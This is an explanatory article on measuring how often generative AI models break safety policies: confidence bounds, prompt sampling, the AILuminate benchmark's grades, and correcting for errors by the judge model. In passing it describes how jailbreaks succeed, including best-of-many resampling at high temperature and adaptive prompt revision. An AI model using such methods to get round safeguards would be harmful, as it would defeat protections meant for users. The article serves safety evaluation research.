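# Statistical safety testing of generative models and harms outside the tested categories

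## What a violation rate measures

Statistical safety testing estimates how often a generative AI model breaks a set of rules about its output. A tester sends the model a large number of prompts, judges whether each response breaks the rules, and reports the share that do. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. Like a factory inspector who cannot check every item, the tester checks a sample of responses and draws conclusions about the rest.

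Testers need statistics partly because users can type far more prompts than anyone could try, and partly because the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a rule-breaking answer the next. A chat assistant writes its answer one fragment of text at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment and uses those probabilities to draw one at random, and an early draw can change everything that follows. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely fragments. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely one.

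*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between runs. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random draws). Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. One request for copyrighted text drew two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven full ones. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between runs, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the labelling model. The percentages may well differ for the largest current systems, but any model that samples its answers can behave this way.

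### The parts of a test

A violation is a response that breaks the safety policy, which someone has to write before anyone can count violations. Policies are more specific than a ban on certain subjects. Under the policy described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), an industry benchmark, a response may describe violent crime or give information about it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Such policies usually come with a harm taxonomy, the list of harm categories on which the developer builds the test, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. The set of prompts is called the prompt suite. The judge is the person or model that labels each response as a violation or not. Large tests produce thousands of responses, so the judge is usually another language model.

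In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a chat assistant with 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories, the same structure as the official AILUMINATE suite, and collects one response to each prompt. An automated judge flags 240 of the 12,000 responses, or 2.0%.

### The rate behind the count

That 2.0% describes 12,000 particular responses, but the developer wants to know how the assistant tends to respond to prompts of this kind. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the statistical distinction between an estimate, which a tester computes from data, and the estimand, the fixed but unknown quantity that the estimate is meant to approximate. They draw a comparison with a drug trial, where the share of patients who survive three years matters mainly as evidence about patients outside the trial.

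Here the estimand is the violation rate: the probability that a response is a violation, for a stated model, prompt distribution and sampling setting. Write $Q$ for the test distribution, from which the tester draws prompts, and $M$ for the model at its chosen settings. Let $h(x,y)$ equal 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is then

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,h(x,y)\,].$$

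If the model's answer to one prompt is sampled repeatedly, the share of violations approaches that prompt's elicitation probability. $V$ is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, each weighted by how often $Q$ produces it. In the invented test, $Q$ gives each of the 12 categories equal weight, so $V$ is the plain average of the category rates. The headline figure would be 2.0% whether the 240 flags were spread evenly, with 20 in each category, or all fell in one category, which would then have a rate of 24% while the other eleven had none.

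The function $h$ gives the correct verdict under the policy. A judge only approximates $h$, missing some violations and flagging some compliant responses, so 2.0% is, strictly speaking, the share of responses that the judge flagged.

Raising the temperature, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text), tightening the policy or using a different mix of prompts defines a different $V$ and can change the rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a harm rate is not a property of the model, since a tester can change it without changing the model. Formal guarantees are limited in the same way. Each guarantee about a safety judge in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) holds for one combination of prompt distribution and response-generating model,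 and a tester who changes the generator has to recompute it on newly labelled samples.

Because $V$ is an average, it also does not show how the violations are spread over prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts through the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B. With five responses per prompt, 7.50% of responses were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, the rate was 7.54%, but about twice as many prompts (1,554) produced at least one unsafe response. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate, but far too few to identify which prompts could fail.

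The invented test collects only one response per prompt, so it provides even less information about individual prompts. If the true rate is 2%, every prompt might have a 2% chance of eliciting a violation, or one prompt in fifty might elicit one every time and the rest never. The developer would expect 240 violations in either case. But a user who asked the same question a hundred times would expect about two violations in the first case, and either none or a hundred in the second.

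### From a count to a confidence bound

Suppose a tester draws a prompt from $Q$ at random and samples one response. The result is a violation with probability $V$, however the elicitation probabilities are spread. If the tester does this $n$ times independently, the number of violations $K$ follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin:

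$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} V^{k} (1-V)^{n-k}.$$

A measured violation rate depends partly on luck. If a model's true rate is 4%, or one response in 25, a test of 50 prompts will produce two violations on average. But only 28% of such tests will produce exactly two. Another 27% will produce one, and 13%, or about one in eight, will produce none.

In practice the tester knows the count and has to reason back to the rate. Say the count was two out of 50. A true rate of 4% would explain that easily. So would 8%, at which 23% of tests give two violations or fewer. At 12.1% the chance of so low a count drops to 5%, and beyond that it keeps falling. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance reaches 5%. For an observed count $k$ it is the value $u$ that solves

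$$P(K \le k \mid V = u) = 0.05.$$

A tester who sees two violations in 50 responses can report an observed rate of 4% and an upper bound of 12.1%.

The "95%" describes the method. If the tester repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, the true rate would stay the same, but the count and the bound would vary. In at least 95% of the repetitions, the bound would lie above the true rate. Nobody can tell from a single test whether its bound is too low. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below 12.1%. To calculate that probability, the tester would also need to specify how plausible each possible rate was before the test.

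The calculation assumes independent trials, which real tests only approximate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) uses the binomial model for repeated responses to a single prompt but calls it a practical approximation, because conditions on the company's servers can affect many responses at once. Ignoring this correlation makes the margin of error too narrow. Prompts can also be related, and fifty rewordings of one request provide less information than fifty separate requests.

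Even if the samples are perfectly independent, the bound accounts only for random sampling error. If the judge is biased or the prompts are unrepresentative, a larger sample makes the estimate converge on an incorrect violation rate.

### Violation, hazard, harm and risk

People use these words loosely, and safety claims often go wrong by sliding from one to another. Safety engineers keep them apart. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that an advanced AI system is safe, gives the engineering definitions: a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. Harm itself is the damage done. The list in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical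 infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. (The OECD uses "AI hazard" a little differently, for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.)

A violation is a breach of a written policy, whether or not it causes harm. Under the AILUMINATE policy on medical advice, a response that gives such advice needs a disclaimer, and annotators must ignore whether the advice is correct. An accurate answer about a dose of paracetamol, given without a disclaimer, therefore counts as a violation, though it probably hurts no one. A dangerously wrong dose with a disclaimer passes, though it could put the user in hospital. Such a rule is sensible because annotators can agree on whether a disclaimer is present far more easily than on whether medical advice is sound. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop their taxonomy to assess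 the risk of actual harm.

A violation rate also doesn't measure severity. The function $h$ assigns 1 to both a verse of a copyrighted song and working instructions for a nerve agent. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on such pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled justification for the levels. The reviewers also warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

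The developer can't estimate risk from the assistant's 240 flags alone, because the test doesn't measure how often real users send such prompts, how often someone acts on a violating response, or how bad the results are when they do.

### Three inferences in a safety claim

If the developer announces that the assistant is safe to release because its violation rate is about 2%, that conclusion depends on three inferences: from the sample to the test distribution $Q$, from $Q$ to the deployment distribution $P$ (the inputs the assistant receives in real use), and from violations in the listed categories to harm in general.

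The binomial model uses the number of violations in a sample to bound the violation rate under $Q$, and the bound tightens as the number of prompts grows. The tester can largely meet the model's conditions by drawing prompts at random, keeping them independent, and checking the judge against careful human labels.

Testing more prompts does not show how the violation rate under $Q$ relates to the rate in deployment. To show why, Kaur considers a model that misbehaves only on a certain group of prompts, which $Q$ almost never produces but real users send all the time. The test finds no violations, yet the deployed model misbehaves constantly. For the invented assistant, the group might be requests in Portuguese. If the developer wrote every test prompt in English, even a million of them would provide no information about Portuguese, and the violation rate among users in Lisbon could be anything.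 The test can also overstate the violation rate. A suite of harmful requests is much harsher than ordinary traffic, so an assistant that fails 2% of it may fail only a tiny fraction of what people really ask. In both cases the developer needs a linking assumption, for example that each category's violation rate is the same in use as in the test and that the share of traffic in each category is known. The evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the test.

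Going from the listed categories to harm in general requires the largest inference. A developer who calls a model "safe" without qualification is making a claim about unlisted harms too. Kaur also divides an evaluation's task into three conditions, but the last is narrower, asking whether a model that refuses the tested wordings would refuse reworded versions and new kinds of attack. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested only risks that their designers had defined in advance, and two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. About two-thirds used isolated, single-turn exchanges, as the invented test does.

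Even if the assistant had no violations and its test prompts matched real use exactly, it might still weaken a lonely user's judgement over months of conversation while every reply stayed within the policy. Each of those replies has $h = 0$, so the violation rate does not count this harm, however many people it affects. To rule it out, the developer must assume either that the 12 categories cover every harm that matters or that any harms they omit are rare or mild. The 12,000 responses provide no evidence for either assumption.

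## Choosing the quantity to estimate and drawing the prompts

Before anyone writes a prompt, the developer of the hypothetical assistant has to decide which system the violation rate will describe and what the rate will count. Either decision can change the published figure several-fold, even if the language model stays the same.

### The system under test

A chat product usually includes other components besides the language model. The developer may add one filter to catch harmful requests before they reach the model and another to catch harmful answers before they reach the user. The system prompt and temperature also affect the model's answers. Suppose the assistant's 240 flagged responses came from the bare model, and an output filter would have blocked 180 of them. Users of the finished product would have seen 60 violations in 12,000 responses, so the product's violation rate would be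 0.5%, while the bare model's would be 2.0%.

AILuminate, published by the nonprofit industry association MLCommons, tests the whole product. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the system under test as everything between the arrival of a prompt and the production of a response, including filters, temperature and system prompt. A change to any of these makes it a different system. Filters can affect the grade. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, earned a "Fair" through the company's programming interface and a "Good" with output moderation added. A smaller Mistral model moved up by the same step. MLCommons advises readers to look up the grade for the configuration they use.

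Which system to test depends on the decision. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the bare model's rate matters most, because anyone who downloads them can leave the filters off. If customers can only reach the assistant through the developer's own servers, the product's rate is closer to what they will experience. The bare model's rate is still useful in that case because it shows how much depends on the filters. Comparisons between companies are harder because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, a company can add safeguards behind a programming interface. A table that ranks hosted products against downloadable models may therefore partly reflect differences in their filters.

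The test settings should match those users get. AILUMINATE requires testers to use the product's default temperature and other options, or those the vendor clearly recommends. It also forbids companies from advertising a grade for a system whose prompt, weights or safety features differ from those tested. A company that adds a new system prompt to a graded model has to present the resulting system as untested.

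### What the rate counts

A tester can count responses, prompts, conversations or users. Each gives a different rate, and readers often can't convert one into another afterwards. For example, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) had drawn a flag, with five responses sampled per prompt. If a single flagged response was enough to flag a prompt, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were flagged, and the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

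A rate per response can't be converted to a rate per prompt either, because it doesn't show how the violations are spread over prompts. Suppose the developer samples five responses per prompt and counts every prompt with at least one violation. If 2% of the invented assistant's responses are violations, the share of prompts counted could be anywhere from 2%, if the same prompts fail every time, to $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%, if all prompts carry the same risk.

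A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, so a rate per conversation means little without a stated length. A rate per user also depends on who sends the requests. If 10,000 users each send 12 harmful requests and 2% of the replies are violations, all 2,400 violations could go to just 200 users. If every reply carries the same independent risk, about 2,150 users would see at least one. A company that wants to know how many customers will see a violation needs a rate per user, which a suite of isolated prompts can't provide.

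### When two rates are comparable

Most published comparisons concern attack success rates. An attack, or jailbreak, is an attempt to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and the attack success rate is roughly the share of requests for which the attempt works. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons support no conclusion. They consider a comparison meaningful if it has both conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, which means that the reported rates measure those quantities.

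Their main example compares two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, against 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Greedy Coordinate Gradient runs a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to the request, and the testers then sampled one response to the final version. Generation Exploitation varies the sampling settings without changing the request. The testers drew eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model selected the most promising response, and the attack counted as a success if the judge flagged it.

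So 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds, while 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 does. The extra attempts make an enormous difference. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

The same request would add 0.01 to the average on one scale and 0.98 on the other. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two numbers aren't enough to establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives the older method 392 attempts, taken from the 500 versions of the request that its search produces.

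They then tested whether the sampling settings mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at each setting, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

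Repeating a plain request can rival elaborate jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to the 7B model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of 17 methods reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is not reliable, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack and counts the best of many tries first show that it beats plain repetition.

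The best-of-many rate can still be worth estimating, because a determined attacker can regenerate a response many times. The best of 392 is the relevant figure for that attacker, while the single-response rate applies to someone who asks once and gives up. The tester has to choose the rate that fits the threat, report the number of tries, and compare the rate only with others that allow the same number.

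### Drawing the prompts

The violation rate is an average over the test distribution $Q$, so the way a tester draws prompts decides what the average is about.

In representative sampling, the tester draws at random from the messages people actually send. The resulting rate estimates how often the assistant breaks its policy in ordinary use, at least for the period and users sampled. Ghosh and colleagues considered recorded prompts almost impossible to obtain for a shared benchmark because of users' privacy, though a developer may be able to use its own logs. A random sample may also contain too few rare requests to estimate how the assistant handles them. If one message in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, a sample of 12,000 will contain about one such request.

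In adversarial sampling, the tester writes or generates prompts that seem likely to make the model fail. A successful prompt proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often users will encounter it. A failure rate is still meaningful if the tester fixes the attacks in advance and draws them from a defined collection. It is harder to interpret once the attacker adapts to the model's answers, because it then depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. In a pilot study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the testing company PRISM Eval used a tool that revises its prompts in response to the model. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision.

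Stratified sampling divides the possible prompts into categories, or strata, and draws a set number from each. The invented test does this with 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories. It guarantees enough prompts for a separate estimate in every category, however rare the category is in real use. The tester can then combine the estimates using any set of weights. If $V_c$ is the violation rate in category $c$ and $w_c$ is that category's weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then

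$$V = \sum_c w_c V_c.$$

Suppose a model has rates of 4% and 0.2% in two categories. With equal weights, the overall rate is 2.1%. If the first category makes up 5% of traffic and the second 95%, weighting by traffic gives $0.05 \times 4\% + 0.95 \times 0.2\% = 0.39\%$ for the same responses. Equal weights may be a sensible way to compare versions of a model, but here they overstate the model's rate in use by a factor of about five.

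A tester can also weight categories unintentionally. Suppose the tester had collected 1,500 prompts for the first category and 500 for the second, perhaps because prompts for the first were easier to write. Pooling the results would give 61 violations in 2,000 responses, or 3.05%, but this rate would weight the first category three times as heavily as the second only because it had more prompts. The tester can avoid this by calculating each category's rate separately and then applying chosen weights. To forecast the rate among real users, the developer still needs an assumption about how test results relate to deployment.

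Failure rates can differ between categories because one set of prompts is harder than the other. If the assistant fails 4% of its hate prompts and 0.2% of its privacy prompts, it may be weaker on hate, or whoever wrote the hate prompts may have been better at provoking failures. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another, and they know of no principled method for matching difficulty across categories. Comparing the rates does make sense if both sets of prompts come from real harmful requests to the deployed system, because the rates then show where the assistant fails more often in use.

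### Prompts that don't test the policy

A large suite can still contain poor questions. The jailbreak study used 160 plain requests, ten from each of 16 categories based on companies' usage policies, and presented them all as harmful. Some categories had success rates between 0.8 and 0.94 with no jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts, they found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another that asked how adult website subscriptions work. Answering either would not violate the policies on any reasonable reading. They judged that complying with one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

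Many of the borderline prompts were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, not requests to do it. A model that answers "yes, tell me about your campaign" has not yet produced any campaign material. A suite of such prompts can make a well-behaved assistant look dangerous. Adding more of them won't help, so someone has to check the prompts against the policy before collecting more.

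### Templates and paraphrases

Writing thousands of different prompts takes a lot of work. One easier way to make a suite look bigger is to combine a few requests with many standard disguises, such as a claim to be a safety researcher or an instruction to answer in character. Combining 40 requests with 25 disguises gives 1,000 prompts but only 40 different requests. Another way is to reword each request slightly. The questionnaire on failure modes that accompanies AILUMINATE calls both practices "bulking", and one remedy it lists is to report the number of original prompts and templates alongside the total.

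Related prompts make the margin of error wider than the total number of prompts suggests, and they can also shift the estimate. If a model fails 5 of 50 unrelated requests, its failure rate is 10%. Adding 50 rewordings of one request that it always refuses lowers the rate to 5%, although the model is no safer. Testers can prevent this by grouping related prompts into families and giving each family a fixed weight, regardless of its size. Rewordings are then useful for checking whether the model still refuses a request when the phrasing changes.

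AILUMINATE's suppliers could derive prompts from new seed prompts, provided the results were not essentially the same prompt. They also had to hand over the templates. An analyst can use these to group the variants, which is very hard to do from the finished text alone.

### Hidden prompts and overfitting

A developer who sees the test prompts can train the model to refuse them, and the score will improve much more than the model's behaviour on other prompts. This overfitting can also be accidental, because a published suite can end up in the web text that developers use for training. Chouldechova and colleagues give this as an example of how a procedure can stop being a valid measurement when it is repeated on a later version of a model.

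The usual defence is to keep some prompts secret. AILUMINATE has a practice set for developers and an official set for grading. Both are drawn at random from one pool, so a system that has not been tuned to the practice prompts should score about the same on each. A much better practice score is a warning sign. For the official test, MLCommons gives developers only the final grade report, without the individual failures, and keeps its judge secret. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

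Keeping prompts secret has limits. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the tester has to send it the hidden prompts, and MLCommons warns that a company that records them could easily end up training on them. Testers also can't use hidden prompts from the same pool as the public ones to detect a model that has adapted to the style of the people who wrote the pool. The model would score well on both sets, and both scores would be too high as estimates of how it does on prompts written by anyone else.

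### AILUMINATE in detail

AILUMINATE v1.0 documents most of these choices, so it is a useful suite to study. Its 12 hazard categories fall into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The nonphysical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy. The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialized advice, which a developer may have good reason to allow in some products.

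The practice and official sets each contain 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 per category. The prompts represent two types of user with malicious or vulnerable intent: a naive user, who asks outright, and a knowledgeable user, who knows a little about AI safety and might offer a misleading excuse for asking. They don't represent expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses.

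MLCommons chose three companies from more than 25 candidates to write the prompts. Each company supplied roughly the same number, spread evenly over categories and user types. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. The suite is a stratified sample with equal weights, drawn from commissioned prompts, and its proportions do not reflect how often people make such requests.

MLCommons turns the violation rate into one of five grades. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The other four depend on the ratio between the system's rate and that of a reference system. MLCommons builds the reference from the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and in each category, so at least two accessible models always earn "Good" or better.

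| Grade | Violation rate required | Range if the reference rate is 15.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate | above 0.1%, up to 7.7% |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate | 46.3% or more |

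To earn "Excellent", an assistant can have at most 12 of its 12,000 responses flagged by the judge overall, or one of 1,000 for a single category. The lower grades depend on the reference rate, so the same performance can earn almost any of them. The invented assistant's 2.0% would be "Very Good" against a reference rate of 5%, "Good" against 2%, "Fair" against 1% and "Poor" against 0.5%. The reference will probably improve as small open models do, so a grade needs to be reported with its date.

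The 15.4% in the table comes from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a related test. Its charts put the grade boundaries at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. On that scale, a system is graded "Good" even if the judge flags one in five of its responses. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the original AILUMINATE judge flags too many responses, and if the jailbreak test's judge does the same, the true rates are lower. Even so, MLCommons goes too far in calling "Good" the "minimum acceptable level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot. The grade shows only that a system resembles the better small open models, which may not be safe enough themselves.

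None of the 15 systems on the MLCommons results page for v1.0 reached "Excellent". Four were "Very Good", including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B. Eight were "Good", including GPT-4o, two were "Fair" and one was "Poor". Developers have long since replaced these 2024 systems. Some published grades also disagree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Mistral Large with external guardrails as "Very Good", one grade higher than MLCommons does.

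*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the jailbreak test, which dates from October 2025. The test applies publicly known jailbreaks to prompts from the practice set and compares the share of acceptable responses with and without the attack. The same judge labels both sets of responses, so the comparison avoids the mismatch between one response and 392. The sample was 39 open-weight systems, which MLCommons did not name. Under attack, 35 of them received a lower grade, six of them two steps lower, and none scored above "Good".

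MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the family of benchmarks had grown to 59,624 test prompts and covered 109 models by May 2026. The main MLCommons benchmark page still listed the safety test as v1.0 in June 2026, with results in English and French. The jailbreak test was still a v0.5 draft, although Goel and colleagues had planned a full version for the first quarter of 2026.

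Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers only single exchanges and omits bias, environmental impact and the accuracy of medical advice. Its English prompts and guidelines follow American cultural norms, and the public had no formal chance to comment on them. Errors by the judge can make the uncertainty around a score span more than one grade.

AILUMINATE assigns each violation to the prompt's category, so if a defamation prompt elicits instructions for fraud, the violation counts against the defamation grade. A category's grade therefore describes how the system responds to one kind of request, which is not quite the same as how often it produces one kind of harmful content.

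The benchmark also doesn't measure usefulness. A system that refused every request could earn "Excellent". MLCommons regards such a system as an outlier, and its rules forbid developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the tested topics. A developer who wants to rule out needless refusals has to run a separate test with harmless prompts.

### Where the categories come from

Every stratified suite needs a list of categories, and for years each research group made its own. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers had used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. With so many to choose from, a company could report the ones it liked, so *HELM Safety* ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks, which cover six areas of risk. That made scores easier to compare, but Stanford HAI found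 that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, and suggested that the tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to separate them.

*AIR-Bench 2024*, by Zeng, Yang and colleagues, took its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The researchers collected the risks named in these documents and organized them into a four-level taxonomy with 314 categories at the most detailed level. They found that earlier suites had usually based their categories on previous research, intuition or common sense. Those categories therefore differed between suites and did not match the risks that regulators had specified, so a good score was weak evidence of compliance with any particular rule.

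A list based on laws and policies is easier to defend, but it still covers only what legislators and companies thought to write down. Most of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed share that limit. A longer list also leaves fewer prompts for each category. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per detailed category, so a single violation moves a category's rate by more than five percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point in AILUMINATE, which has 1,000 prompts per category.

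## Judging the responses and correcting for the judge's errors

A person judging the assistant's 12,000 responses at one a minute would need 200 hours, and would have to start again with every new version. Most developers therefore use a judge model and ask people to check only a small part of its judgments. Ghosh and colleagues regard the judge's errors as the largest source of uncertainty in AILUMINATE's scores.

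### Calibrating the judge

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of compliant responses it clears. The developer estimates both by calibrating the judge, which means having people label a sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and then comparing their labels with those verdicts.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) gives a typical example. A human annotator labelled 185 responses, sampled to include extra unsafe ones, and a judge from a second company rescored 250. The researchers also tried a simple keyword detector, which marked under 1% of responses as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

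*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 270 responses and reported a false positive rate of 3.7%, which is 10 false alarms divided by all 270 responses. The paper's other figures imply that only about 75 of the responses were safe, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. A developer who took the judge's specificity to be 96.3% would expect far too few false alarms.

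Judges also err in different directions. The judge in that study missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms, so the researchers treat their violation rates as lower bounds. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, the judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, and the researchers treat their rates as upper bounds.

A judge's accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judge models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Using a single pair of error rates for all 12 categories could therefore make the invented assistant look safer than it is on specialized advice.

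### Why most flags can be false

Suppose the invented assistant's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.985, and 68 of the 12,000 responses are violations. The judge correctly flags about 61 of them and misses 7. It also wrongly flags 1.5% of the 11,932 compliant responses, or about 179, so about three-quarters of its 240 flags are false.

Most of the judge's flags are false alarms because compliant responses outnumber violations by about 175 to 1. If half of the responses were violations, about 98% of its flags would be correct.

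Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. This judge labels 98.4% of the responses correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would label 99.4% correctly. The certificates in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* bound this kind of average error, so even a certified error rate of 1% would not show that a judge can find rare violations.

Real judges can do much worse than the invented one. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety judges on about 35,000 responses to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. The judges caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. Most of the judges did much better on undisguised requests. The reference labels came largely from other models, with experts checking samples.

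WildGuard, the judge with the fewest false alarms, was correct in 65% of its flags on a test where about a fifth of the responses were unsafe. If its error rates carried over to the invented test, it would flag about 370 compliant responses and 16 violations, so only 4% of its flags would be correct.

### Working back to the true rate

The developer sees the 240 flags but not the 68 violations. Write $V$ for the true violation rate, $p$ for the flagged rate, and $\mathrm{Se}$ and $\mathrm{Sp}$ for sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from violations that the judge catches and from compliant responses that it wrongly flags:

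$$p = \mathrm{Se}\,V + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-V).$$

Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{p + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the invented assistant it gives

$$V = \frac{0.020 + 0.985 - 1}{0.90 + 0.985 - 1} = \frac{0.005}{0.885} \approx 0.56\%.$$

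The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.990, the estimated true rate would be 1.1%. If it were 0.980, false alarms would explain all 240 flags and the estimate would be zero. If a developer estimated specificity from 1,000 labelled compliant responses and the judge wrongly flagged 15 of them, the developer could not confidently rule out either value.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is approximately

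$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-V)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + V^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test responses, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of compliant responses and violations in the calibration set. With $n = 12{,}000$, $m_0 = 1{,}000$ and $m_1 = 100$, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from zero (a rate can't be negative) to about 1.5%.

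About 90% of the variance comes from the specificity term, which doesn't shrink as the developer adds prompts. With 120,000 prompts, the top of the interval would fall only from 1.46% to 1.42%. Labelling 10,000 compliant responses would narrow the interval to between 0.17% and 0.96%, but that is nearly as much work as labelling the whole test.

The correction is still much better than using the raw score. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

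### Checking the flags and looking for misses

The judge flagged only 240 responses, so people could read them all. They would throw out the 179 false alarms and confirm 61 violations, and the developer would no longer need to know the judge's specificity. The review would establish that at least 61 of the 12,000 responses, or 0.51%, were violations. But it would not show how many violations were among the 11,760 responses that the judge cleared.

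In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers used several jailbreaks on four open models and had people check 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The reviewers considered 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. In one comparison, the attack that had the highest success rate according to the judge had the lowest one after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

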